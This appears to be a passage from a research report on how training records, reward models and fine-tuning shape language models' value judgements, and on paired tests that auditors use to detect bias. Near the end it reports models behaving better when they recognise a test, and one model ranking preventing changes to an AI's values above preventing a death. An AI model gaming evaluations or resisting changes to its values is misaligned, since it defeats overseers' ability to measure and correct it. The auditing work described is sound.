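The simplest mechanism is how often two things appear together in the training text. Most defendants in published criminal appeals have already been convicted, so a model trained on those opinions will tend to predict guilt when it continues a story about an accused man. That prediction is reasonable for appeals, but it becomes a value judgement if the model uses the same association to advise an employer about someone who was once arrested.

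Fine-tuning can also amplify the more common opinions in the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned models on survey answers that mixed the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in different proportions. When the models answered directly, they gave the more common group's view even more often than it appeared in the examples. If an agency fine-tunes a model on decisions that went against claimants 70 per cent of the time, the model could therefore reject more than 70 per cent of claims.

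A model may also treat an office's categories as the natural ones because its training text offers no others. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and prompted them about later events. The largest model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treated the EU as a dynastic union. These are errors of fact, but a model trained on tables that classify an unmarried couple as a "nonfamily household" could make a similar mistake about what a family is.

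The wording of a record can influence how a model assigns blame. In case files, a note that a mother "refused" a visit probably comes before a sanction more often than a note that she "missed" one, and a model that predicts text well has to learn this pattern. If "refused" later appears in a prompt, the model may lean towards a sanction, even if "missed" could have described the same events. Stigmatising notes had a comparable effect on medical students and junior doctors in the sickle cell experiment. An auditor needs paired tests to find out whether such notes affect a model.

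Official prose might have extra influence, partly because developers sometimes repeat it in training, as they did with the parliamentary debates in the Comma models. The official style can also make a prejudice harder to spot. Kocur gave two of the Polish models a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller one wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. The larger one wrote what looked like a demographic analysis, with invented figures that contradicted each other within three lines. A filter that looks for insults might catch the first text but miss the second. However, it remains a conjecture that a model gives official prose more weight than other text when it makes a judgement.

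### Knowing an assumption and endorsing it

A model can predict the text of a record without applying the record's assumptions to new cases. Historians would want a model to be able to describe how a poor law official in 1850 distinguished deserving from undeserving paupers, but not to sort today's claimants in the same way.

"Endorsing" here describes a model's behaviour and implies nothing about whether it has beliefs. Suppose a model's training data include old files that treat unmarried mothers as less deserving. If the model correctly describes this attitude when asked about the files, it has learned about the assumption. If it ranks a married mother above an unmarried one with the same needs when nobody has mentioned the files, it is acting on the assumption.

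Three kinds of behaviour are evidence that a model endorses an assumption: it applies the assumption without a cue such as an old date or a request to imitate an official, the assumption changes its decision and not just its description, and it keeps applying the assumption despite a fact that should rule it out. For example, if a prompt states that a bus strike made a claimant miss her appointment and the model still recommends a penalty for lack of effort, it is probably applying a learned rule about missed appointments.

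A model can also recognise an assumption without objecting to it. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites a study by Jotautaitė and colleagues which found that language models reliably detect statements that discriminate against animals but rarely condemn them. An auditor who tested only detection would therefore judge such models too favourably.

Tests of imitation measure what a model knows, not how it behaves by default. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions built from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Models have to answer as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s might have. When models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than models trained only on historical text, but none of the models was fully persuasive. Even a perfect imitation of a Victorian opinion would not be evidence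 that the model would give the same opinion to someone who asked for advice.

Base models are harder to interpret because they have no consistent voice of their own. When one continues a newspaper column from 1905, it may only be predicting the rest of the column. Neutral prompts are more informative, but even those show which text the model assigns high probability, which is not quite the same as what it would recommend.

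### Models trained only on old text

The clearest evidence that a corpus can pass on its outlook comes from models trained only on text from before a certain date:

| | TypewriterLM | talkie | Wieszcz-XIX (largest model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and end date | English, 1913 | English, 1930 | Polish, 1918 |
| Weights | 7.24 billion | 13 billion | 349 million |
| Training text | 54 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 6.7 billion tokens |
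| Main sources | Books, nearly all from Harvard's library | Books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | Mostly newspapers and other periodicals |

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) warn that their model, talkie, "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on". Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Time Machine Experiments*. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, which talkie completed with a verdict and a reason. It called hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

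Yakura and colleagues sampled many completions from talkie, discarded incoherent or long-winded ones, and favoured the most common position. The examples are therefore fairly typical of talkie's answers to the 12 questions, but the researchers chose only those 12 from about 420.

The same researchers randomly assigned 240 people to interact with talkie or GPT-5.5. Before and after, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, the average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. So the difference in outlook between the models was large enough to change people's view of the past. But Yakura and colleagues warn that talkie's answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed, and that it differs from modern models in much more than the date its training data ends.

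Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computation, to allow a fairer comparison. Underwood and colleagues tested both base models on whether they gave a genuine period answer a higher probability than the alternatives. On fill-in-the-blank questions, talkie chose the period answer 39.5 per cent of the time and its twin 18.2 per cent. On questions that called for a specific social perspective or literary form, talkie did so 24.9 per cent of the time and its twin 13.6 per cent. The training text is the obvious explanation for the gap, but some of the alternatives were wrong only in style, so the test partly measures phrasing.

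Kocur's work on the Polish models shows how much the prompt matters. The largest model readily produced antisemitic text when the prompt named the topic. Kocur then gave it 2,577 neutral prompts, and 12.4 per cent of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Of 32 such continuations read by hand, three were prejudiced. This implies that the model produced prejudiced text for roughly 1 per cent of the neutral prompts, but with only three cases the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

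Modern influences can still reach historical models. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War, and Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge its answers in post-training. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that TypewriterLM had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act because some journals in its corpus were dated by their first issue. They note that modern social values could leak in too, and would be harder to detect than a date. Such leaks would probably make a model's verdicts more modern, so they are unlikely to explain talkie's answers about marriage.

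### Why a few records in a mixed corpus would do less

These models are an extreme case because their training text contains nothing from a later period. Talkie's corpus no doubt includes people who disagreed about corporal punishment, but it contains none of the later research or changes in the law. In a modern corpus, a court opinion appears alongside news reports, campaigners' websites and law review articles that criticise it.

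A simplified formula shows the difference. Suppose a model keeps track of which source a piece of text resembles. Its probability for a judgement y, given a prompt x, is then

p(y | x) = Σ w_s(x) × p_s(y | x),

where p_s is how often source s makes that judgement, w_s is the probability that text like the prompt comes from that source, and the sum covers all the sources. In a historical model, every source is old.

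Suppose writers of court text blame tenants who miss a hearing 90 per cent of the time, and writers of all other text do so 30 per cent of the time. If w for court text is 1.9 per cent, the share of case law in the main training mix of the first Comma model, the model will blame the tenant 31 per cent of the time, only about one percentage point more than it would without the court text.

But w depends on the prompt. Even if court opinions are a small share of the corpus, they may supply half of the text about missed eviction hearings, in which case the model will blame the tenant 60 per cent of the time. A prompt laid out like a court file could raise w further. The same model might then judge tenants more harshly when a housing office uses it to process cases than it does in casual conversation. An auditor should therefore test the model with prompts in the format that officials will use.

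The formula treats sources as more separate than they are in real models, where a pattern learned from one may spread to others. It also leaves out post-training. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own files is closer to the historical case, since those files may be the only text in that stage of training.

The historical models also do not show what official records contribute. Books make up more than 99 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus, while parliamentary debates make up 0.36 per cent and proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, 0.07 per cent. Luo and colleagues describe the result as "one possible 1913 worldview" and did not study how changing the mix of sources would affect it. Underwood and colleagues add that the written record is a biased sample of the past, and that a model of texts may not be a model of the people who wrote them.

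### What reward models inherit

Developers often train a reward model to score a language model's answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model starts out as an existing language model, then learns from pairs of answers in which a person, or sometimes another AI system, has marked the better one. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the reward model keeps some of the values it started with even after this training.

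They studied ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half of them variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking about the worst thing. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, so the results didn't depend on which answers a model generated.

The researchers then compared how the models had ranked words from two lists that psychologists use. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as expected if the rankings reflect the models' preferences and not just the familiarity of the words.

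The difference was moderate, and both groups of models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Results from a second dictionary were less clear. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the models that ranked authority, loyalty or sanctity words higher on the positive prompts also ranked them higher on the negative prompts. A model that ranks "authority" words higher on both kinds of prompt may simply assign those words a higher probability regardless of the question.

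To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues examined two small language models from the same families, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The probabilities these models gave to the words showed the same split in both the base and instruction-trained versions. The researchers also compared larger instruction-trained models from the two families. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" relative to "Love" more than the Gemma model did, and the gap generally grew with model size.

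A standard formula explains why a base model's leanings can persist even under a neutral reward model. If training with a reward works ideally, the tuned model is

π_tuned(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π is the probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how much the reward counts compared with staying close to the base model. The tuned probability is proportional to the base probability, so reward training adjusts the base model's probabilities instead of replacing them.

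Suppose the base model gives "she failed to attend" 20 times the probability of "she could not attend". Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for the other removes Z and leaves

tuned ratio = 20 × exp(β × [r("failed") − r("could not")]).

The two answers become equally likely when the exponential equals 1/20, which requires the reward for "could not" to exceed the reward for "failed" by ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. That is about 3 points of reward if β is 1, and about 0.3 points if β is 10. If the difference were only 1/β, "failed" would still be about seven times as likely as "could not".

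The problem is worse given the finding about reward models. If the reward model comes from the same family and also leans towards "failed", by 1/β, the ratio rises from 20 to about 54, because the base model's leaning counts twice, once through its own probabilities and once through the reward.

Preference data can reduce such leanings. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stabilised about a third of the way through training. Narrowing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family that leans even more strongly towards communion than Gemma, still differed from the other two after that many pairs.

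A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences also kept a large gap. The researchers used a training method meant to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too.

The study is strong evidence that a developer's choice of base model affects the values of later systems, but weaker evidence about how those values would affect real decisions, since most of its tests used one-word answers to very general questions. It also does not identify what in pretraining caused the difference between Llama and Gemma. The models differ in design as well as data, and their developers have not published the data. More court opinions in one corpus, more self-help books in the other, or different filtering rules could each fit the results.

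### Whether values survive later training

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts inside 14 models, half base and half instruction-trained. They gave the models short scenarios about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and recorded the internal activity each scenario produced. For each concept, they subtracted the average activity for the other scenarios from the average for that concept's scenarios, which gave a direction in the model's internal space.

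These directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concepts. The structure was already present in base models, and post-training changed only parts of it. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along one of the directions, its moral answers shifted predictably, so the model was using the concept when it answered. But a model needs to distinguish authority from care whichever it favours, so this is mainly evidence that the model knows these concepts, rather than that it endorses them.

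Two studies trained particular values into models before post-training, then checked what remained afterwards. Seawell and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues (2026) cut a model's misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent by adding text about well-behaved AI to its pretraining data. Post-training weakened the effect but reportedly did not erase it.

Seawell and colleagues' own experiment started from a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic examples of compassion towards animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 programming examples, then tested them in English:

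| | Compassion towards animals | General moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| After helpfulness training | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| After programming training | 65.2% | 71.9% |

The compassion score fell by about 25 points after helpfulness training, although nothing in the training data was meant as an argument against compassion. The small rise after programming training could be due to chance. In tests in other languages, the score was also much lower after helpfulness training than after programming training, though all the fine-tuning data were in English.

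The compassion test had only 30 English questions, and a single AI model marked the answers. General moral reasoning also fell, so helpfulness training may have made the answers worse overall instead of removing one value. The experiment did not include a version of the model that had never received the compassion examples, which would have helped to settle this. For someone training on records, the result suggests that post-training can accidentally weaken an earlier value, and that the subject matter of the new data matters. Relying on this to remove a bias would be unwise, because the same process could remove a safeguard.

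The October 2026 study by Liu, Xu and colleagues tested deliberate removal. They fine-tuned 11 copies of a Llama model on mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, from all of one to all of the other. They then trained each copy again on every mixture. To measure the result, they counted the questions on which the model matched each group's majority answer and calculated

agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

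so 0.5 means that the model sided with both groups equally.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring every copy back to 0.5 with a mixture between 40 and 60 per cent. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one, left much more of the original leaning. With balanced data, the copies stayed close to where they had started, and strongly partisan ones needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to reach 0.5. After some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture brought the copies back to 0.5.

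Whether a leaning survives therefore depends heavily on the method used to remove it. An agency that finds its model too harsh on claimants might not fix the problem by adding equal numbers of lenient and harsh decisions to the training data. However, these leanings came from fine-tuning, and those a model absorbs from trillions of tokens in pretraining may be easier or harder to remove.

Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the partisan models' outputs. The smaller models picked up the partisan leanings even when those outputs contained no explicit questions about opinions. If the assumptions in court opinions can spread in the same way, a model could acquire them from another model's synthetic text, and anyone taking an inventory of its training data would find no court opinions.

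### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have isolated administrative records as the cause of a frontier model's value judgement. None of the studies above varied the amount of administrative data and then measured the model's judgements.

The closest experiment is *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026), which trained two small models of the same design on classical Chinese books selected to end at 1840, one with later records of the Chinese imperial court and one without. Liu measured how much harder it was for each model to predict accounts of events after 1840 than accounts of events up to 1820, expressed as a ratio relative to a modern model. Adding the later records lowered this ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models began to diverge at the decade where the added records start.

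This is good evidence that official records measurably affected a model's knowledge, but it doesn't show whether they affected its judgements. A model that predicts an account of a rebellion more accurately may or may not have become more likely to side with the emperor. To find out, a researcher would have to ask both models to judge the rebels.

The models in that comparison had 294 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. The effect on judgements could shrink in a larger model trained on many more competing sources, or it could grow, as the gap between Llama and Gemma generally did.

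## Testing a model's judgements for the records' assumptions

An auditor can find out whether a finished model acts on an assumption without knowing where the model learned it, usually with a paired test. The auditor gives the model two versions of a case that differ in only one feature. If the model's decisions differ in the same direction over many such pairs, that feature is affecting them.

### Writing the pairs

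The auditor starts by turning an assumption found in the records into a prediction that could prove wrong. For example, the auditor might predict that the model will recommend a sanction (a benefit cut) more often when a file says the claimant "failed to attend" an appointment than when it says she "could not attend". A claim such as "the model blames claimants" is too vague to test.

Real files with the personal details removed make the best test material, because they have the length and clutter of the files the model will process in use. Both versions of a file need to state the same facts, including any reason for the absence. "Could not" conveys a little information, so if the file gives no reason, a model that is more lenient towards the claimant described that way may be responding to that information. If both versions say that her bus never came, the clerk's choice of verb should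 not change the model's judgement.

The auditor should fix the scoring rules before the first run. These rules cover what counts as a sanction, how to score refusals and garbled answers, how many pairs to run, and how big a gap would matter. An auditor who settles these points after seeing the answers can nearly always choose rules that produce a gap or hide one.

Names suggest sex, ethnicity and age, so each name should appear equally often in both versions. If the model picks from a list, the order of the options should vary too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research showing that an option's position and an answer's length influence models' judgements.

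Testers should normally put each version in a separate conversation. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found more bias when a model saw two dialect versions of a tweet together than when it saw each alone. An office that handles one file at a time should therefore test the versions separately, but one that ranks applicants against each other should test them side by side.

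Two further sets of cases make the results easier to interpret. In the first, the change is trivial, such as a different appointment room, which shows how often the model's answer changes for no good reason. In the second, the change should matter, such as a hospital admission on the day of the appointment. Only this second set would identify a model that is useless because it gives every claimant the same answer, since such a model would show no bias.

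### A worked example

Suppose an auditor runs 400 pairs of files through a model. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The model recommends a sanction in 152 of the "failed to attend" versions, or 38 per cent, and in 104 of the "could not attend" versions, or 26 per cent. The pairs break down like this:

| | Sanction for "could not" | No sanction for "could not" |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanction for "failed"** | 82 | 70 |
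| **No sanction for "failed"** | 22 | 226 |

The model gave the same answer to both versions in 308 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the other 92. If b is the number of pairs that changed in the predicted direction, c the number that changed the other way and n the total, then

gap = (b − c) / n = (70 − 22) / 400 = 12 percentage points,

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(92 − 5.76) / 400 = 2.3 points.

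The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 7 to 17 points. If the wording had no effect, the 92 changes should have split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 70 to 22 would be extremely unlikely.

In 22 pairs, the model favoured the version that said the person "failed" to attend, but this may be chance, since many models give varying answers to the same prompt. If the auditor ran one version of each file twice and 40 answers changed, about 20 in each direction, then 22 would be roughly what chance produces.

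The interval also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor had made all 400 pairs from 20 files by swapping in 20 names, the real uncertainty could be much larger, because a quirk of one file would appear in 20 pairs. Adding files usually reduces that uncertainty more than adding names.

A 12-point gap is large enough to matter. In an office with 10,000 similar files a year, the model would recommend about 1,200 more sanctions if clerks always wrote "failed" than if they always wrote "could not". The test doesn't show why the model responds to the word, which takes different methods to find out.

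### The stigmatising-notes experiment

The sickle cell experiment on medical students and junior doctors compared two notes about the same imaginary patient. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on nine leading language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1. It used four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a disorder that causes widespread pain.

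For each condition, clinical experts wrote a neutral note and then changed up to 21 words, phrases or sentences, seven of each of three types:

| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatising wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
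| Maligning | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. Each condition had 15 versions of the note: the neutral one, nine with one, four or seven changes of a single type, and five with one to 21 changes of mixed types. The researchers combined each version with 128 sets of patient details such as name, age, gender and race, making 1,920 queries per model and condition.

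The models chose between four treatments, which the researchers had scored in advance. For sickle cell pain, a non-opioid painkiller scored 0, two modest opioid doses each scored 50 and a larger opioid dose scored 100. The order of the options varied.

All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading stigmatising notes, though by very different amounts. Altering one sentence shifted the decisions significantly, and the effect grew steadily as the number of altered sentences rose to seven. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment scores most. The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race, so an auditor who varied only those details would have found little wrong with these models.

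Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the worst-performing model in each condition. Letting the model reason at length before answering reduced the effect without removing it, and helped less when the note contained many stigmatising phrases. Asking the model to rewrite the note neutrally first, using a prompt that defined all three types of language, worked less well than the extra reasoning. An agency that adds an instruction to ignore judgemental language should therefore run the same pairs again to see whether the instruction works.

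The study describes the clinical facts as unchanged, but its sickle cell notes differ in more than tone, which is a weakness. In the neutral note, the man has trouble getting to an appointment because he has to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatising note mentions the wheelchair but records only that he "no-showed", and adds that he has been swearing at a nurse. The models may therefore be responding partly to different facts. These differences are unlikely to explain everything, though, because most of the doubt phrases change little except the tone, and they had the largest effect on treatment.

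Each of the four conditions also had only one basic note. The 128 sets of patient details show that the result holds for different patients with the same basic note, but four notes are a small sample of medical cases.

The experiment shows that these models are sensitive to wording, but not where that sensitivity came from, because "claims" signals disbelief in novels and newspapers as well as in clinical notes.

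### Language models as judges

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the largest paired test of legal decisions. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the trial was broadcast. This produced 177,100 versions covering 65 features. They then gave sixteen models each version separately and asked them to sentence the defendant.

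To isolate the effect of a feature, Hu and colleagues compared the sentences that a model gave to versions of the same case:

ln(sentence in months + 1) = case effect + feature effect + error.

The case effect absorbs everything particular to that judgment, such as the seriousness of the crime. The logarithm stops a few very long sentences from dominating the result.

The researchers tested 96 feature values per model, so at a 10 per cent significance threshold they would expect about 10 to appear significant by chance. They therefore checked whether each model had more significant results than chance would produce, and in the main analysis 14 of 15 models did. On average, changing a feature that should have been irrelevant changed the sentence in more than 15 per cent of cases.

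The models were generally more lenient to women when sex made a difference, and harsher to people registered in rural areas when household registration did. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges. But the models also reacted to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so some of the bias probably came from other text.

Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits along with the rules, so choosing a model for its accuracy could mean choosing a more biased one. Fewer biases were statistically detectable at a higher temperature, which makes answers more random, probably because noise hid them. None of these models was close to being usable as a judge, since their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

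A smaller experiment shows why it is useful to include a feature that ought to matter. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the court, and the precedent supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. The model decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

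GPT-4o followed the precedent and showed no significant response to the defendant's attitude. When the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction every time, while only 40 per cent of the judges did. Without the precedent condition, the experiment could not have shown whether the model was ignoring sympathy or the whole file. The result comes from one case and one fairly old model, though Posner and Saran report that other models behaved similarly.

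Sympathy appeared to influence the judges, but their written reasons never mentioned it. An auditor should therefore score what a model decides and treat its explanation as weak evidence of why it decided that way.

### A divorce in the Czech Republic

In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of family law advice that people without a lawyer might seek. They described a divorce under Czech law and asked four models how to divide the parents' time with the children. In each version, one parent had a problem such as depression, heavy drinking or violence. The parents were called Adam and Eve in half the runs, and Parent1 and Parent2 in the rest. After dropping unusable answers, the researchers had 2,494 results.

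This table gives the average percentage of parenting time each model awarded to the parent with the problem. The last column is the gap between Eve and Adam minus the gap between Parent2 and Parent1.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Extra gap with names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31 | 35 | 33 | 32 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 49 | 32 | 35 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 5 |
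| Llama 3.3 | 38 | 41 | 39 | 42 | 0 |

The subtraction is necessary because Eve and Adam differ in more than their names. Eve, like Parent2, took parental leave and earns less, and either could be a reason for a model to give her more time. For Llama, these differences account for the whole gap. But a model may also guess that a parent who took leave is the mother, in which case the subtraction removes some of the gender bias it is meant to isolate. Swapping the names, so that Adam took the leave in half the runs, would have been a cleaner test.

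Claude gave a father who repeatedly harmed the other parent 27 per cent of the parenting time, but gave a mother who did the same 68 per cent. With neutral labels, it gave the violent second parent 30 per cent. A 68 per cent share for the mother leaves 32 per cent for the father, which is close to the violent parent's share in the other two cases, so the model may have sometimes reported the wrong parent's share. This is a guess that cannot be checked from the stored results, because Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the models' full answers. They describe their results as preliminary and ran no significance tests. Auditors should keep every raw answer and read some of them, especially the surprising ones.

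### Race, dialect and newer models

Two early studies helped establish this kind of testing. In 2023 Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues showed that four commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race, such as supposed differences in lung capacity. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models statements with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English. The models associated speakers of African American English with worse traits and were more likely to recommend convicting them or sentencing them to death. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race, but still responded negatively to the dialect.

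Newer models still show the dialect effect, though it can be small. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models on 260 statements by imaginary tenants, neighbours and roommates. For each statement, they measured

q = log p(adjective | dialect) − log p(adjective | Standard American English).

For negative adjectives such as "shady", q averaged 0.154 for African American English and 0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin, so they were roughly 17 and 13 per cent more probable than after the same statement in Standard American English.

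Abdullah and Orji also measured how much the probabilities moved when the only difference was whether a person liked red or blue, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger. For Nigerian Pidgin, the models raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet", which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The study measured word probabilities, so it cannot show that any of these models would turn down a tenant.

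### When the altered feature is relevant

A difference between two versions is a fault only if the feature should not have affected the decision. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese. The prompts said that the children differed in only one respect, such as race or family income. The models chose the poorer child in 40 of 42 decisions, and most models usually rated Black and Hispanic children as higher risk than white children.

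Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so the answer is defensible as a statement about averages. It is much harder to defend if "all other conditions are equal" includes diet, income and neighbourhood, because these could explain most of the difference in the averages. The prompts do not specify which meaning is intended. When comparing town and country children, Western models tended to choose the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, which suggests that they were relying on familiar averages. None of the models used language that the researchers considered stigmatising, so a filter for offensive words would not have flagged any of their answers.

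Hu and colleagues excluded cases where a feature was legally relevant. For example, they did not test the effect of a defendant's occupation in bribery cases, where holding public office can be part of the crime. Even so, the level of the court was one of the features with the most bias. More serious cases usually go to higher courts, so a model might treat the court as a clue to the seriousness of the crime. That inference is reasonable if the file is vague, but poor if the file already describes the crime in full.

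Auditors should decide in advance what the law or clinical guidance allows a feature to affect. A claimant's number of children can properly affect how much she receives, but not whether she was to blame for missing an appointment. If a feature matters only as evidence of another fact, the test pairs should state that fact directly. If the feature still changes the decision, the model is using it as more than evidence of that fact.

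### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

It would take less work to ask a model about its values. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models from six developers 116 short scenarios that psychologists had already tested on Americans, such as a girl who takes the car after her father has told her not to. The models generally judged cruelty and unfairness more severely than the human respondents did, and disloyalty and disobedience less severely. This method is useful for comparing models, but a model that judges teenage disobedience leniently might still judge missed appointments harshly.

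The stigmatising-notes experiment provides direct evidence of the problem. Huang and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes towards a patient, such as how much they respect the patient and how likely they think the patient is to exaggerate. Attitude scores fell sharply for every model and condition, while the effect on treatment varied widely. For sickle cell patients, attitude scores fell most but treatment scores fell least. Claude's attitude scores fell least, but GLM, a Chinese model, had the most stable treatment decisions, so a hospital that chose a model by its questionnaire results could have picked the wrong one.

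Opinion surveys have a related weakness. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with those of survey respondents in hundreds of demographic groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models typically scored 0.83 for closeness to each group's answers, but only 0.06 for reproducing the differences between groups. A model could therefore match the public's average view of benefit claimants and still attribute the harshest views to the wrong groups.

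### Deployment context and models that notice a test

A model's choices can also depend on the task it is given. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 2026) asked five models to make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The question came either on its own or as part of a task to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

In one experiment, the models compared countries on qualities such as how democratic they are or how interesting their culture is. Changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37 per cent of comparisons. The researchers also tried rewording the question for one model, which significantly changed its choices in 10 per cent of comparisons, against 37 per cent when they changed the task. A second experiment covered outcomes such as saving lives or receiving money. The models ranked these outcomes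 in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5.

In the school essay, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions for the video script and in none for the other tasks. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question often gave results further from the average than the other settings did, so it was not a neutral baseline.

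The role assigned to a model can also change its judgements. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) used 20 models as simulated jurors and found that the political outlook assigned to a juror strongly affected the severity of the verdict. A benefits office should therefore test a model with the system prompt, form layout and file length it will use in practice, and repeat the test whenever one of them changes.

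Finally, a model may behave better because it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A tidy half-page case about "Mr F" that mentions his race for no apparent reason is easy to recognise as a test, and showing two versions in the same conversation makes it easier still. This may partly explain why the patients' demographic details had so little effect in the stigmatising-notes experiment, although developers may also have trained that bias away.

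An auditor can reduce the risk by changing one phrase in a realistic file and mixing both versions with ordinary work, on a copy of the system whose output affects nobody. As a check, the auditor can also run some of the same pairs in an obviously artificial form. If the gap between versions is 12 points in realistic files and 2 points in artificial ones, the model may have recognised the artificial files as a test, or the difference in format may have changed its judgement. In either case, the realistic figure is the better guide to how the model will treat claimants.

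## Tracing a judgement back to the records

A paired test can show that a model recommends more sanctions when a file says that a claimant "failed to attend", but not where the model learned to do this. It could have picked up the same attitude from news stories about benefit cheats, novels about feckless tenants or forum complaints about neighbours who don't work. To attribute the judgement to the records, an auditor needs evidence that the model would have judged differently if it hadn't been trained on them.

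Facts are easier to trace than attitudes. When Majithia and Simperl marked answers about British benefits, they could attribute some correct details to other websites because the government's website didn't include them. An attitude such as "claimants should try harder" can't be attributed this way, because it reads much the same in a tribunal decision as in a tabloid.

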